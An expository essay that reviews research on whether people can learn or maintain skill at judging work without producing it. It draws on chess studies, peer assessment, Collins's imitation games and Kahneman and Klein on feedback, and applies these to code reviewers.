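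Some faults in written work, like a fracture on an X-ray, recur in a recognisable form and can be confirmed. Examples are a misspelt name, a duplicate invoice, or a database query that includes whatever a user typed, which may let an attacker run commands. A firm could train reviewers on several hundred past examples mixed with sound work, correcting each judgement immediately. Chen and colleagues' result with difficult images suggests that the examples should resemble what reviewers meet at work. If an AI model writes the code, the firm would have to update the examples whenever a new model makes different mistakes.

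The fault in binary search shows a limit of this approach. A reviewer today could learn from labelled examples to suspect any line that adds two positions and halves the sum, without having written a search. But for two decades nobody could have labelled that line as a fault, because nobody had noticed it was wrong. Other faults are not visible in the work at all. For example, a program may do exactly what its documentation promises but not what the customer needed.

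## Learning from other people's work in chess and in peer assessment

Serious chess players spend much of their time studying games that other people played. They also play in tournaments, where each result moves their *rating* up or down. A novice has a rating of about 800, a master at least 2200 and the world champion nearly 2900. Researchers can use these ratings to investigate how much skill comes from studying games and how much from playing them.

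A chess rating measures how well someone plays, which is production. Chess research therefore mainly tests whether studying work makes people better at producing it, while the argument about reviewers depends on the reverse, whether producing work makes people better at judging it. But if players can improve by studying other people's games, the premise that a producer's knowledge comes only from producing is false. A rating also partly reflects judging, because choosing a move requires rejecting several bad ones.

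### Stored patterns

Modern research on chess skill began in the 1940s with Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and international chess player. As Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues (2016) describe, he gave chess players positions and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. According to Ericsson (2006), the expert and world-class players first formed a quick impression of the position, which brought some promising moves to mind. They then worked through what would follow from each, and even the best players sometimes found a better move while doing this.

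Strong players are also much better than weak ones at remembering a position they have seen only briefly. This advantage almost disappears when the pieces are arranged at random, so strong players don't simply have better memories. William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that strong players recognise familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*. A king tucked into the corner behind three pawns, with a rook beside it, is five things for a beginner to remember but only one for a master.

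Chase and Simon thought that these patterns also help players choose moves, because recognising a pattern brings to mind a move associated with it (quoted in Chang and Lane, 2018, *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master*). For example, a player who sees a king hemmed in by its own pawns may think at once of a rook check along the back row. Simon and Chase estimated that a player needs 10,000 to 50,000 hours of practice to store enough patterns to play like a master.

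This theory doesn't require players to have learned the patterns in their own games. A hemmed-in king looks the same in someone else's game, so a player could learn to recognise the danger from a book.

### Studying alone and playing tournaments

Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues (2005), in *The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise*, asked two groups of tournament players (229 and 180 people) to estimate how many hours they had spent on various chess activities. Time spent on serious solitary study was the best predictor of a player's rating, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.48 in the two groups. Grandmasters reported about 5,000 hours of such study in their first ten years of serious chess.

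Gobet and Campitelli gave a similar questionnaire to 104 Argentinian players and found the reverse order (*The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, 2007). The table compares their results with a reanalysis of Charness and colleagues' data that combined the two groups and used each player's highest rating (Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues, *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill*, 2019).

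| | Burgoyne and colleagues | Gobet and Campitelli |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 377 | 104, of whom about 90 reported their hours |
| Correlation of rating with hours of practice alone | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Correlation of rating with the other kind of practice | 0.43 (tournament play) | 0.54 (tournament play, and practice or study with others) |

In the larger data set, players who had studied a lot had usually played a lot too. After accounting for study and lessons, Burgoyne and colleagues found that tournament play explained only another 0.6% of the variation in ratings. The order in which the activities enter the calculation matters, but study still adds more when the order is reversed. The published correlations imply that study explains about 16% of the variation beyond what play explains, while play explains about 1% beyond study.

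These figures don't show that studying caused the higher ratings. The number of chess books a player owned also had a correlation of 0.58 with rating, although owning a book doesn't in itself improve anyone's play. Committed players probably buy more books, study more and have other advantages. Players who win may also be more inclined to study.

Gobet and Campitelli used the same eight predictors as an earlier study by Charness and colleagues, and only group practice and having had a coach were significant. But the two studies conflict less than this suggests. Group practice included studying with other people, and after a tournament game the opponents often go through it together to see where each went wrong, which means examining finished work, some of it the other player's. The difference between the correlations for group practice (0.54) and practice alone (0.42) could also be chance.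 Nine players reported no practice alone, and leaving them out raises the lower figure to 0.49.

Gobet and Campitelli also calculated how much practice 34 of the players had done by the time they became masters. One had practised alone for only 728 hours, but all of them had practised with other people for at least 1,612 hours. Their total practice ranged from 3,016 to 23,608 hours, and some other players had done more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. So practice of either kind does not guarantee skill, and none of these masters had learned from books alone.

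Both studies relied on people's memories of how they had spent their time, sometimes decades earlier. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) avoids this problem by using Chess.com's records of 44,213 players. These players spent more than 90% of their time playing games, yet activities designed to improve specific skills were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement per unit of time as playing games. Players chose their own activities, so those who trained may have been trying harder in general. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that playing whole games is the most efficient way to learn chess.

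### Choosing a move before seeing the answer

Serious chess players study other people's games by choosing moves themselves, so their example doesn't show that people can learn chess just by looking at games. Ericsson describes how they work through a published game between masters one move at a time. Before seeing each move, the player decides what to play, then compares that choice with the master's. If the two differ, the player tries to work out why the master's move was better. Some players do this for as much as four hours a day.

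Suppose the player wants to take an undefended pawn, but the master moved the king instead. The player then finds that taking the pawn would have let the opponent trap the king in three moves. The player has now learned that the choice was wrong and what they had overlooked. Someone who had only read that the master moved the king might have accepted the move without looking for the reason.

Solitary study is therefore a kind of production, in which the player chooses moves without an opponent or a clock and gets feedback on each one by checking it against a known answer. In a tournament, a player may lose hours after a poor move and never find out which move was to blame. The advantage of study over play may come from this quicker feedback and from practising on better games than one's own. That advantage is weak evidence that people can learn by reading passively, because the studies didn't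 separate players who chose a move first from those who just read.

Reviewers usually see a solution before they have tried to solve the problem themselves. A programmer who opens a colleague's change, for example, only has to decide whether it looks right. The programmer could instead read the description of the problem, decide how to solve it, and then look at the change. But the colleague's solution is a less reliable check than a master's move. If the two programmers' solutions differ, the colleague may be wrong, and if they agree, both may have made the same mistake.

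### Practising against a machine

Chess players began to practise against computers long before programmers did anything similar with AI. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) examines how this affected their play, using records of about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had little access to them until 1989. If the computers helped, Western players should have pulled ahead after 1977 and lost their lead after 1989.

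Access to chess computers raised ratings by an average of about 11 points, enough to make a player rated 2000 about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent. The benefit to players who used the computers was probably larger, because the average includes everyone who could have bought one. Western players also improved more when playing white than black. Early computers were better practice partners when they played black, so people who trained with them got better practice as white. This pattern makes it less likely that some other change in the West caused the improvement. Only players weaker than the computers available at the time benefited.

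The players who had access to computers got worse at one thing, taking advantage of an opponent's blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to the computers' consistency. A computer doesn't get tired and overlook an obvious threat, as a human sometimes does, so players who practised against computers saw fewer mistakes of this kind.

To exploit a blunder, a player has to notice it and then find the move that punishes it. We can't tell from the records which step suffered. If it was noticing, these players had become better at producing but worse at detecting a particular kind of error. Practice at producing would then be a poor substitute for seeing such errors.

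A chess computer takes the opponent's place and leaves the player to choose their own moves, whereas an AI coding assistant can do the programmer's own work. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) looked for signs of this among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Yao couldn't observe who used AI, but treated solving more problems at the first attempt and doing fewer quick rounds of debugging as signs of it. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed this pattern more strongly gained less in rating. A difference of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with gaining about 18 fewer points, which is 6% of the average gain.

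The link between AI use and slower progress was smaller among users who also appeared in elite contests that prohibit AI, and in that group it could have been chance. Yao suggests that these people were using AI to support their practice, perhaps by asking it for hints or explanations, while many others were letting it do the work. He notes that people who delegate a task can still learn by reviewing and criticising the result. We can't tell from the Codeforces records who reviewed AI's work in this way, so we can't use them to measure how much it helps.

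### Students who assess each other's work

In *peer assessment*, students grade or comment on work by other students on the same course. Teachers often use it to give everyone more feedback, but researchers can also use it to study what students learn from giving feedback.

In *To give is better than to receive*, Lundstrom and Baker (2009) separated giving feedback from using it. They studied 91 students in nine writing classes at an institute for learners of English. For a semester, the "givers" reviewed anonymous papers but received no comments from other students. The "receivers" learned how to use such comments but reviewed nothing. Every student wrote one sample at the start and another at the end. The givers improved more, and their advantage was slightly clearer in organisation and content than in details such as grammar.

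This is transfer from judging to producing, as in the studies of programming students who learned to write code partly by tracing it. However, Lundstrom and Baker compared reviewing with another useful activity, so the result doesn't show how much the students who gave reviews would have improved without either. They might also have learned as much from just reading the papers.

Cho and MacArthur (2011), in *Learning by Reviewing*, tested that possibility by randomly assigning 61 undergraduates in a physics laboratory course to review other students' reports, to read them without reviewing, or to do neither. The reviewers then wrote better reports than either of the other groups. Assessing other people's work was evidently more useful than only reading it. This fits the account of solitary chess study, in which the player has to commit to a move before seeing the master's. The size of the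 benefit is uncertain, though, because each group had only about 20 students.

Larger reviews find that peer assessment as a whole has a modest benefit. *The Impact of Peer Assessment on Academic Performance* (Double, McGrane and Hopfenbeck, 2020) combined 54 studies and found an average improvement of 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. Peer assessment improved performance by 0.28 standard deviations more than teacher assessment did. Its advantage over self-assessment was 0.23 standard deviations, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference.

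In *Does peer assessment promote student learning?*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found almost the same average effect, 0.29, across 58 studies. The benefit was substantially larger when students had been trained to assess. Reviewing may teach more when people know what to look for, but courses that train their assessors may also be better taught in other ways.

Most students in peer assessment both give and receive comments, so these averages don't isolate the benefit of reviewing. Some of the improvement presumably comes from acting on other students' advice. Experiments that separate the two roles are much better evidence of what reviewers learn, but there are far fewer of them.

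### Which part of reviewing teaches

A student who reviews an essay may find faults, diagnose them, suggest fixes and grade the essay. Any of these could be what improves the student's own writing.

Lu and Law (2012), in *Online peer assessment*, analysed the grades and comments that 181 secondary-school students gave each other's projects. Students whose comments identified problems and made suggestions tended to do better on their own projects. The grades students gave did not predict how well they did on their own projects. If the comments caused the difference, a reviewer who only approves or rejects work will learn little from it.

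But able students probably write more useful comments to begin with, and this alone could explain the link. Lu and Law's result also can't separate the effect of finding a problem from the effect of proposing a solution. An experimenter could separate them by randomly assigning students to mark faults, to mark and explain them, or to also rewrite the faulty passages, with the same total time for each group.

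Proposing a repair is close to producing, so the answer affects the premise that knowledge comes only from producing. If most of the learning comes from proposing repairs, then students learn from reviewing largely because it makes them write, just as chess players learn from other people's games by choosing moves. The premise would then hold in a weaker form, in which producing small pieces in response to someone else's work is enough. If students learn as much from finding and explaining faults, the premise is harder to defend.

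In either case, the students in these experiments were still writing for their courses, and the researchers measured their writing. Nobody tested whether the students had become better at finding faults, or whether an expert who had stopped writing would keep that ability by reviewing. Reviewing probably does something to preserve an expert's knowledge, since it builds a beginner's, but an expert may get less from it. In Lundstrom and Baker's study, the students who gave feedback improved more if they were at the lower level of English, perhaps because those at the higher level had less to learn from their classmates' papers. Chess players can avoid this problem by studying the games of stronger players, but a senior reviewer has less choice and may spend most of the week reading work by less skilled people.

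## Critics, editors and the knowledge gained by talking with practitioners

The chess players and students who learned from other people's work were also playing and writing themselves. Many respected critics, however, have never painted a picture or composed a song, and many editors have never written a book. If they judge well, they must have gained their knowledge some other way, perhaps by studying many works or by spending years talking with the people who make them.

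### Hume's true judge

According to Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste*, a true judge of the arts has five qualities: good sense, delicacy, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Delicacy means noticing small things in a mixture. Hume borrows an example from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. Both find it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Each kinsman had detected a fault, but neither identified its cause or noticed what the other had tasted.

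Hume recommends "practice in a particular art" and "frequent survey or contemplation" of one kind of beauty. Although "practice" could mean making things, his example is someone looking at finished works, and he never asks a critic to have written a poem. At first this person can say only hesitantly whether a work is good or bad as a whole. After seeing many works, the same person can tell which parts succeed and how well. Hume adds that people gain skill in judging "by the same means" as skill in execution, which suggests that they learn to judge by judging. He also wants critics to examine any important work more than once and to compare works from different ages and nations, because someone who has heard only crude ballads won't notice that they are crude.

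If Hume is right, the acquisition claim is false for the arts. But he gives no evidence that such critics judge accurately, and it is hard to see what evidence he could have given. The kinsmen could point to the key, but for a poem, Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of true judges, so nobody can use it to check whether those judges are right. He thinks good works keep their admirers for centuries, but a critic won't live to see that. Connoisseurs who attribute paintings can sometimes get a clearer answer. If one dates a picture to 1650 and a chemist finds that the original paint contains a pigment invented in 1800, the connoisseur was wrong.

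### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to say how. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes this *tacit knowledge* as knowledge that is hard to state in propositions and takes considerable experience in real settings to acquire. If an editor's sense that a paragraph has gone wrong is tacit, a textbook can't teach it. Doing the work then looks like the obvious way to learn it, so tacit knowledge seems to support the acquisition claim.

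Polanyi's examples don't support the claim that judging work requires practice at producing it. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he treats connoisseurship as tacit, like physical skill, and says that wine tasters, tea tasters and doctors who diagnose disease all need long experience under a master's guidance. But tea tasters gain their experience by tasting tea, and many have presumably never grown any. The chick sexers who could not say how they decided had likewise learned by sexing chicks. These examples show that people can't learn to judge from written rules alone, but practice at judging may be enough.

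### Learning a field by talking about it

The Cardiff sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think that people can also pick up tacit knowledge through conversation. They use *contributory expertise* to mean the ability to contribute to a field, for instance by building its instruments or doing its calculations. *Interactional expertise* is fluency in the language that practitioners use to discuss their work. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they argue that someone can acquire this fluency, and with it an understanding of the work, without ever doing the work. Fluency takes much more than learning technical terms, because using a language is itself a practice that relies on a lot of tacit knowledge. A newcomer has to learn, for example, which objections practitioners take seriously.

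Collins's main example is himself. In 1972 he first interviewed physicists searching for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. For about ten years from the mid-1990s, he went to most of their conferences. He could not do a calculation or help to build a detector, but he found that he could hold technical conversations with the physicists.

One of these conversations, in 2000, came close to a review. Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, was planning detectors four kilometres long. He told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise to the level LIGO needed, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which increases the light in the instrument and which the larger detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that adding it could introduce new noise,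 though he thought this would take hard work to solve and was not a fundamental problem. Collins had found a weak point in an expert's argument, but he was drawing on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist, so the criticism came partly from someone who had done the work.

Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, points out that scientists too usually judge work of a kind they have never done when they review papers or sit on funding committees, because a physicist practises only one or two of the specialties in a large project. If these reviewers are good judges, the acquisition claim can't be true in its strictest form. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of an earlier book by Collins and Evans, objects that a physicist from another field would still referee a paper better than a sociologist fluent in the field's language, because experience of doing any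 physics helps. On this view, reviewers need practice at producing work, but not necessarily in the specialty they are reviewing.

### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with a version of the parlour game that inspired the Turing test. A judge who belongs to a particular group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who also belongs to the group and one who pretends to. The pretender passes if the judge can't tell from the answers who is pretending.

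Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, tried the game with colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colour. Judges with normal colour vision could not tell their answers from those of people who see colour normally. In later games, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people, who mostly spend little time talking with the blind, passed as blind only 13% of the time. The difference is very large, though few people played.

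Collins then took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and Collins and a second physicist from the field answered them. Nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The format helped him, because mathematical questions were banned and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style.

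By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year, and he repeated the test to see whether his expertise had faded. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports the results. Nine people answered eight new questions, and several groups of markers scored each answer from one to four without knowing who had written it. The table shows average totals out of 32.

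| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from Collins | Marks from 2 physicists in other fields | Marks from 2 social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 22 | 19 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 18 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 18 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 18 | 20 |

Collins's answers scored almost as well as the specialists' own, but his marking is more relevant to reviewing. He gave the specialists ten points more than the astronomers and twelve more than the social scientists, separating the groups at least as sharply as the specialists did. The two physicists from other fields separated them by only about four points, and one hardly separated them at all. This is some evidence against the view in *Physics World*, although two markers is a very small sample and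 the test still contained no calculations to check.

Collins also marked some correct answers as wrong. One question asked why engineers might build a future detector underground. He thought the main reason was that wind changes the density of the air, and therefore its gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors. Physicists had believed this ten years earlier, but had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground matter more. A reviewer who made this kind of mistake would report an error where there was none. Collins estimates that his fading knowledge lowered the marks he gave the specialists by about two points out of 32.

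Collins had never produced any physics, so he must have lost this knowledge by losing touch with physicists rather than by giving up production. A programmer who moves into reviewing might get worse at judging programs for the same reason, and talking regularly with people who still write them might be enough to prevent it. Collins thought a short conversation would have corrected most of his technical errors. He found it harder to replace his knowledge of the physicists themselves, which he had used to judge how seriously to take what each of them said. He knew about 20 of the 45 people who sent the emails he saved from two days in 2015, and he guessed that he would have known 40 a few years earlier.

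### Fluent talk and bodily skill

Collins and Evans's boldest claim is that someone who has learned a field entirely through talk could, in principle, do as well as a practitioner in any test that involves only language. In Collins's example, a person who has been blind and in a wheelchair from birth could come to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player by talking with players. Collins and Evans call this claim a conjecture and say they did not really believe it when they began testing blind people.

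They based it partly on Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), the philosopher Evan Selinger objects that Collins understates how much people need their bodies to acquire a language, noting that even Madeleine had a body with a front and a back. Collins concedes that he had shown less than he thought, but replies that Selinger's argument requires only a vestigial body. Hubert Dreyfus, who with his brother Stuart had described expertise as intuition developed through experience, maintains that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

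People in this dispute disagree about how much of a tennis player's understanding of the serve someone can gain by talking with players. None of them thinks that talking teaches a person to serve. The disagreement matters more for gymnastics judges than for editors and code reviewers, who judge a finished text.

A more serious objection for reviewers, raised by Selinger and Mix (2004) in *On interactional expertise*, is that Collins puts activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and science administrators into one category, although they learn in quite different ways. A theatre critic may have seen a thousand plays and never spoken to an actor, while a science journalist may have learned by interviewing scientists, without examining their data. The critic has had the kind of practice Hume describes, which the imitation game doesn't test.

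Collins and Evans also accept that interactional expertise depends on other people's practice. If nobody played tennis, there would be no language of tennis to learn. They expect a person's fluency to fade or become distorted without contact with players, though they say this needs testing. One reviewer might therefore stop writing programs without harm as long as colleagues keep writing them, but if all the programmers at a firm stop, its reviewers will have nobody there to learn from.

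### Passing as an expert and catching an expert's mistakes

A colour-blind person who can answer questions about colour may still go out in one red sock and one green one. The example shows that someone can talk like an expert and still miss an obvious error. It doesn't support the acquisition claim, because the cause is the person's eyesight rather than a lack of practice at making socks.

A reviewer also has to think of the questions, which someone else chooses in the imitation game. If a judge asked, a fluent talker might correctly explain what happens when two numbers add up to more than a computer can store, yet still read the faulty line in binary search without wondering whether that could happen there. And because the physics test excluded mathematics, passing it is no evidence that Collins would notice a wrong sign in an equation. Collins replies that committees discuss the results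 of calculations and don't carry them out, which may be true, but somebody still has to check the calculations.

Arsal and colleagues changed the game to measure how well people judge. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Three groups of judges then decided whether each description was genuine. One group was made up of sighted mobility specialists, who had taught blind people to get around for 13 years on average.

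| Judges | Sensitivity (d′) when the descriptions were of crossing blind | Sensitivity (d′) when the descriptions were of crossing sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 39 sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The specialists' score for descriptions of crossing blind fell between those of the other two groups, as we would expect if they had learned something from their contact with blind people. But their advantage over other sighted people could be due to chance. The genuine descriptions by blind people were also nearly twice as long as the imitations, so a judge could have done quite well just by picking the longer ones as genuine.

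The last column is harder to reconcile with the idea that fluency makes a good judge. Blind people have listened to sighted people all their lives, and most of those in the earlier games passed as sighted. Yet the blind judges were not reliably better than chance at telling sighted people from blind people pretending to be sighted. The two studies had different participants and tasks, but people seem able to learn to imitate a group without learning to recognise other imitators.

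### Circus professionals who became managers

Collins never did physics, so his experience can't show what happens to judges who used to produce work and then stopped. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) studied 339 circus professionals, who were closer to that position. Some were creators, who invent new acts, some were managers, who choose acts for shows, and some did both jobs. According to Lee (2016), most of the managers had once been creators.

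Each participant watched videos of ten acts from a collection of more than 150 and predicted how much audiences would like them, share them and support them financially. Berg checked these predictions against the responses of 13,248 audience members. Creators predicted the success of other people's new acts more accurately than managers did, mainly because managers undervalued the more unusual acts. But creators overestimated how well their own acts would do. People who both created and managed were more accurate than those who only managed.

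This is what we would expect if the maintenance claim were true. The managers had presumably learned as much as other creators before they were promoted, but they were now worse judges than people who still created. However, Berg didn't follow anyone from creating to managing. Firms may promote creators who already have conventional tastes, and managers may become cautious because they get the blame when a strange act fails.

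INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* reports that 150 people from outside the circus also made predictions, and beat the managers on one measure of accuracy. So people could predict audiences' reactions fairly well without having created an act. They had the advantage, though, of resembling those audiences, much as Aristotle's householder has an advantage over the builder. Experience of creating could also mislead, since creators lost their edge over managers if their own poor ideas had succeeded with audiences.

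Berg also ran a laboratory experiment that avoids the problem of who gets promoted. He randomly assigned participants to think up new products, as creators do, or to write down criteria for evaluating them, as managers do. Everyone then ranked four product ideas that Berg had already tested on consumers. Those who had thought up products were significantly more likely to put the best idea first. Berg argues that inventing requires *divergent thinking*, a search for many different possibilities, and that people who have just done this are more open to unusual ideas. Managers usually skip this step and compare an idea with what has worked before.

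The experiment is good evidence that producing can change how people judge, but weak evidence that managers lose a skill. The participants can hardly have gained or lost much expertise during a laboratory exercise. They probably approached the ranking in a different frame of mind, in which case a manager could get the same benefit by inventing some acts before choosing any. The best of the four ideas was also very unusual, so participants who had only become keener on unusual ideas would have ranked it first even if they were no better at telling good ideas from bad. Producing ideas may therefore have shifted their criterion, in the terms used for reviewers, without changing their sensitivity.

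Predicting popularity also differs from finding errors. An unusual circus act may delight an audience, but an unusual line of code or entry in a set of accounts is often a mistake, so the managers' suspicion of anything unfamiliar might make them better at finding faults. Editors do both kinds of judging. An editor who still writes may be more likely to see promise in a strange novel, but the writing practice won't help much with noticing that a character who died in chapter three reappears in chapter nine. The editor will find out within a year or two whether the novel sold, but may never hear about many of the errors that got through.

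## Feedback: when experience makes a reviewer better

Reviewers who never hear about the errors they missed have little chance to learn from them. This may best explain why, as the maintenance claim implies, a person's knowledge would fade even while they use it every day to review other people's work. If so, whether reviewing alone keeps up a reviewer's skill will depend on what they find out about their own mistakes.

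### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experts whose intuitions were wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein try to explain the difference. They think skilled intuition is simply recognition, as in Simon's account of chess masters. For it to develop, they argue, the situation must contain valid cues, which are features reliably related to what the expert is judging. The expert must also have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is "rapid and unequivocal".

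Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular babies identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Nurses can learn these cues because sick babies show early signs and the nurses soon find out which babies were infected. Stock pickers have no such cues to learn, however long they practise, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict it.

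Code reviewers usually have valid cues. The faulty line in binary search, for example, was visible to anyone who read the code. Their difficulty is getting feedback. They may have read thousands of programs without finding out which of their verdicts were wrong.

Kahneman and Klein also discuss a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed. Livestock judges, soil judges and grain inspectors did well, while court judges, personnel selectors and clinical psychologists did badly. Soil judges can't have learned by producing soil, since nobody makes it. Shanteau attributed the differences partly to how predictable the outcomes were and whether people got good feedback. Because he compared whole professions, his review can't show whether a grain inspector who had also farmed would do better.

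Some professions appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking how much customers owe a company but much worse at recognising signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. We should expect it in code reviewers too. A reviewer may learn within minutes that a line made an automated test fail, but never learn that another line let strangers read customers' records. Years of reviewing could then make the reviewer better at spotting the first kind of fault but not the second.

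### Why confidence is no guide

Reviewers can't make up for missing feedback by relying on how sure they feel. According to Kahneman and Klein, a correct intuition feels no different from an incorrect one. People's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even if the information is poor. A reviewer may therefore feel sure about a tidy program with a clear description, even if its author misunderstood the problem.

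Kahneman had experienced this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he understood each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. More generally, Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

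Kahneman and Klein think that people whose work gives them clear feedback, such as weather forecasters and engineers, are better at recognising the limits of their expertise. A reviewer without feedback may therefore miss faults and also not know which kinds of work to pass to somebody else.

### Feedback that misleads

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if it gives people accurate and timely feedback, and *wicked* if the feedback is missing or misleading. In a passage quoted by the education blogger David Didau, Hogarth contrasts a weather forecaster, who soon learns whether her forecast was right, with an emergency doctor, who typically sees only how a patient responds in the short term. Hogarth points out in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002) that some feedback only makes people more confident in false beliefs.

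*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes an extreme case. In the early twentieth century, a New York doctor became known for diagnosing typhoid before other doctors could. He felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and he was always right because his hands were spreading it from one patient to the next.

Hogarth and colleagues compare the cases people learn from with the cases they later have to judge. Experience can mislead when the two sets differ systematically. For example, a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have performed. People usually assume that the cases they have seen are typical. Even if they know some are missing, it isn't clear how to correct for this.

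A reviewer also learns from an incomplete set of cases. The author usually checks and confirms a fault that the reviewer flags, but a fault the reviewer misses may be discovered months later, in another department, or never.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 items, 50 of which are faulty, and catches 30 of the faults. The reviewer later hears about two of the 20 missed faults. From the 32 known faults, the reviewer would calculate a catch rate of 94%, but the true rate is 60%. The table shows how this changes if the reviewer catches more or fewer faults but still hears about one in ten of those missed.

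| Faults caught (of 50) | Faults missed | Missed faults the reviewer hears about | Catch rate the reviewer sees | True catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 98% | 80% |
| 30 | 20 | 2 | 94% | 60% |
| 20 | 30 | 3 | 87% | 40% |
| 10 | 40 | 4 | 71% | 20% |

A reviewer who went from catching 30 faults to catching 20 would hear about only one more missed fault than before, and could easily blame bad luck. The record of approvals would be even more reassuring. If the reviewer who caught 30 faults raised no false alarms, 950 of the 970 approvals (98%) were right, compared with 95% for someone who approved all 1,000 items without reading them.

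False alarms can be just as hard to notice. Suppose a reviewer calls a harmless line dangerous, and the author rewrites it to avoid an argument. Nobody learns that the original line was fine, and the reviewer remembers catching another fault. Like the doctor with the unwashed hands, the reviewer has made their own judgement look correct.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions describe how people acquire skill, so they don't imply that a veteran will lose it when the feedback stops. Someone who has learned what a dangerous line looks like may keep recognising it for years. But if the veteran starts to slip, or the work changes, they won't find out without feedback. Collins had this problem when he marked correct physics answers as wrong.

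### What producing adds

Producers often find out about their mistakes quickly, without anyone having to report them. A programmer who writes a loop that stops one item too early can run the program and see that the last name is missing from the list. A chess player who leaves a piece undefended sees the opponent take it, and a cook who adds too much salt can taste it. A reviewer who approves the same faulty loop may never hear about it, because a colleague may notice the missing name and fix the loop without telling the reviewer.

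Perhaps, then, producing work makes people better at judging it mainly because it gives them quick feedback. If so, the premise that reviewing alone doesn't maintain knowledge would be true of many reviewing jobs as firms now organise them, but need not be true of jobs that provided the feedback in another way.

The feedback explanation also implies a limit on how much producing work should help a reviewer. Programmers get quick feedback only on faults that show up soon after they write the code, which the one in Bloch's binary search did not. Writing code might therefore keep people good at spotting faults that a test run would have revealed anyway, but help them much less with subtle ones.

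An experimenter could test the explanation by randomly assigning programmers to four groups. Two groups would write short programs, and two would review them. Only one writing group and one reviewing group would see what happened when the programs ran. Everyone would then review a new set of programs, and the experimenter would count hits and false alarms. If feedback is what matters, the writers and reviewers who saw the results should do about equally well, and better than the other two groups. If writing itself helps, writers who saw no results should still do better than reviewers who saw none.

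Writers get feedback on their own errors, which are likely to involve what they don't understand. To give reviewers the same feedback, the experimenter could pair each reviewer with a writer and show the reviewer that writer's programs and results in the same order. If the writers still became better judges, feedback alone could not explain the difference. They would have gained something either from writing the programs or from the errors being their own.

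Novices learned to spot broken hips from corrected examples without producing anything, so feedback can be enough to teach at least some kinds of judging. But Hopman and MacDonald gave both speakers and listeners the correct description after every attempt, and the speakers were still better at catching ungrammatical sentences. Feedback is therefore unlikely to fully explain why producing work improves judgment, at least for beginners learning a grammar. Nobody seems to have separated the effects of feedback and production in experts who stop producing.

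### Wine judges

Wine judges can gain a lot of experience without much feedback, since no later event shows which medal a wine deserved. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested whether they at least judged the same wine consistently. He tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a set of 30 wines that included three glasses poured from the same bottle.

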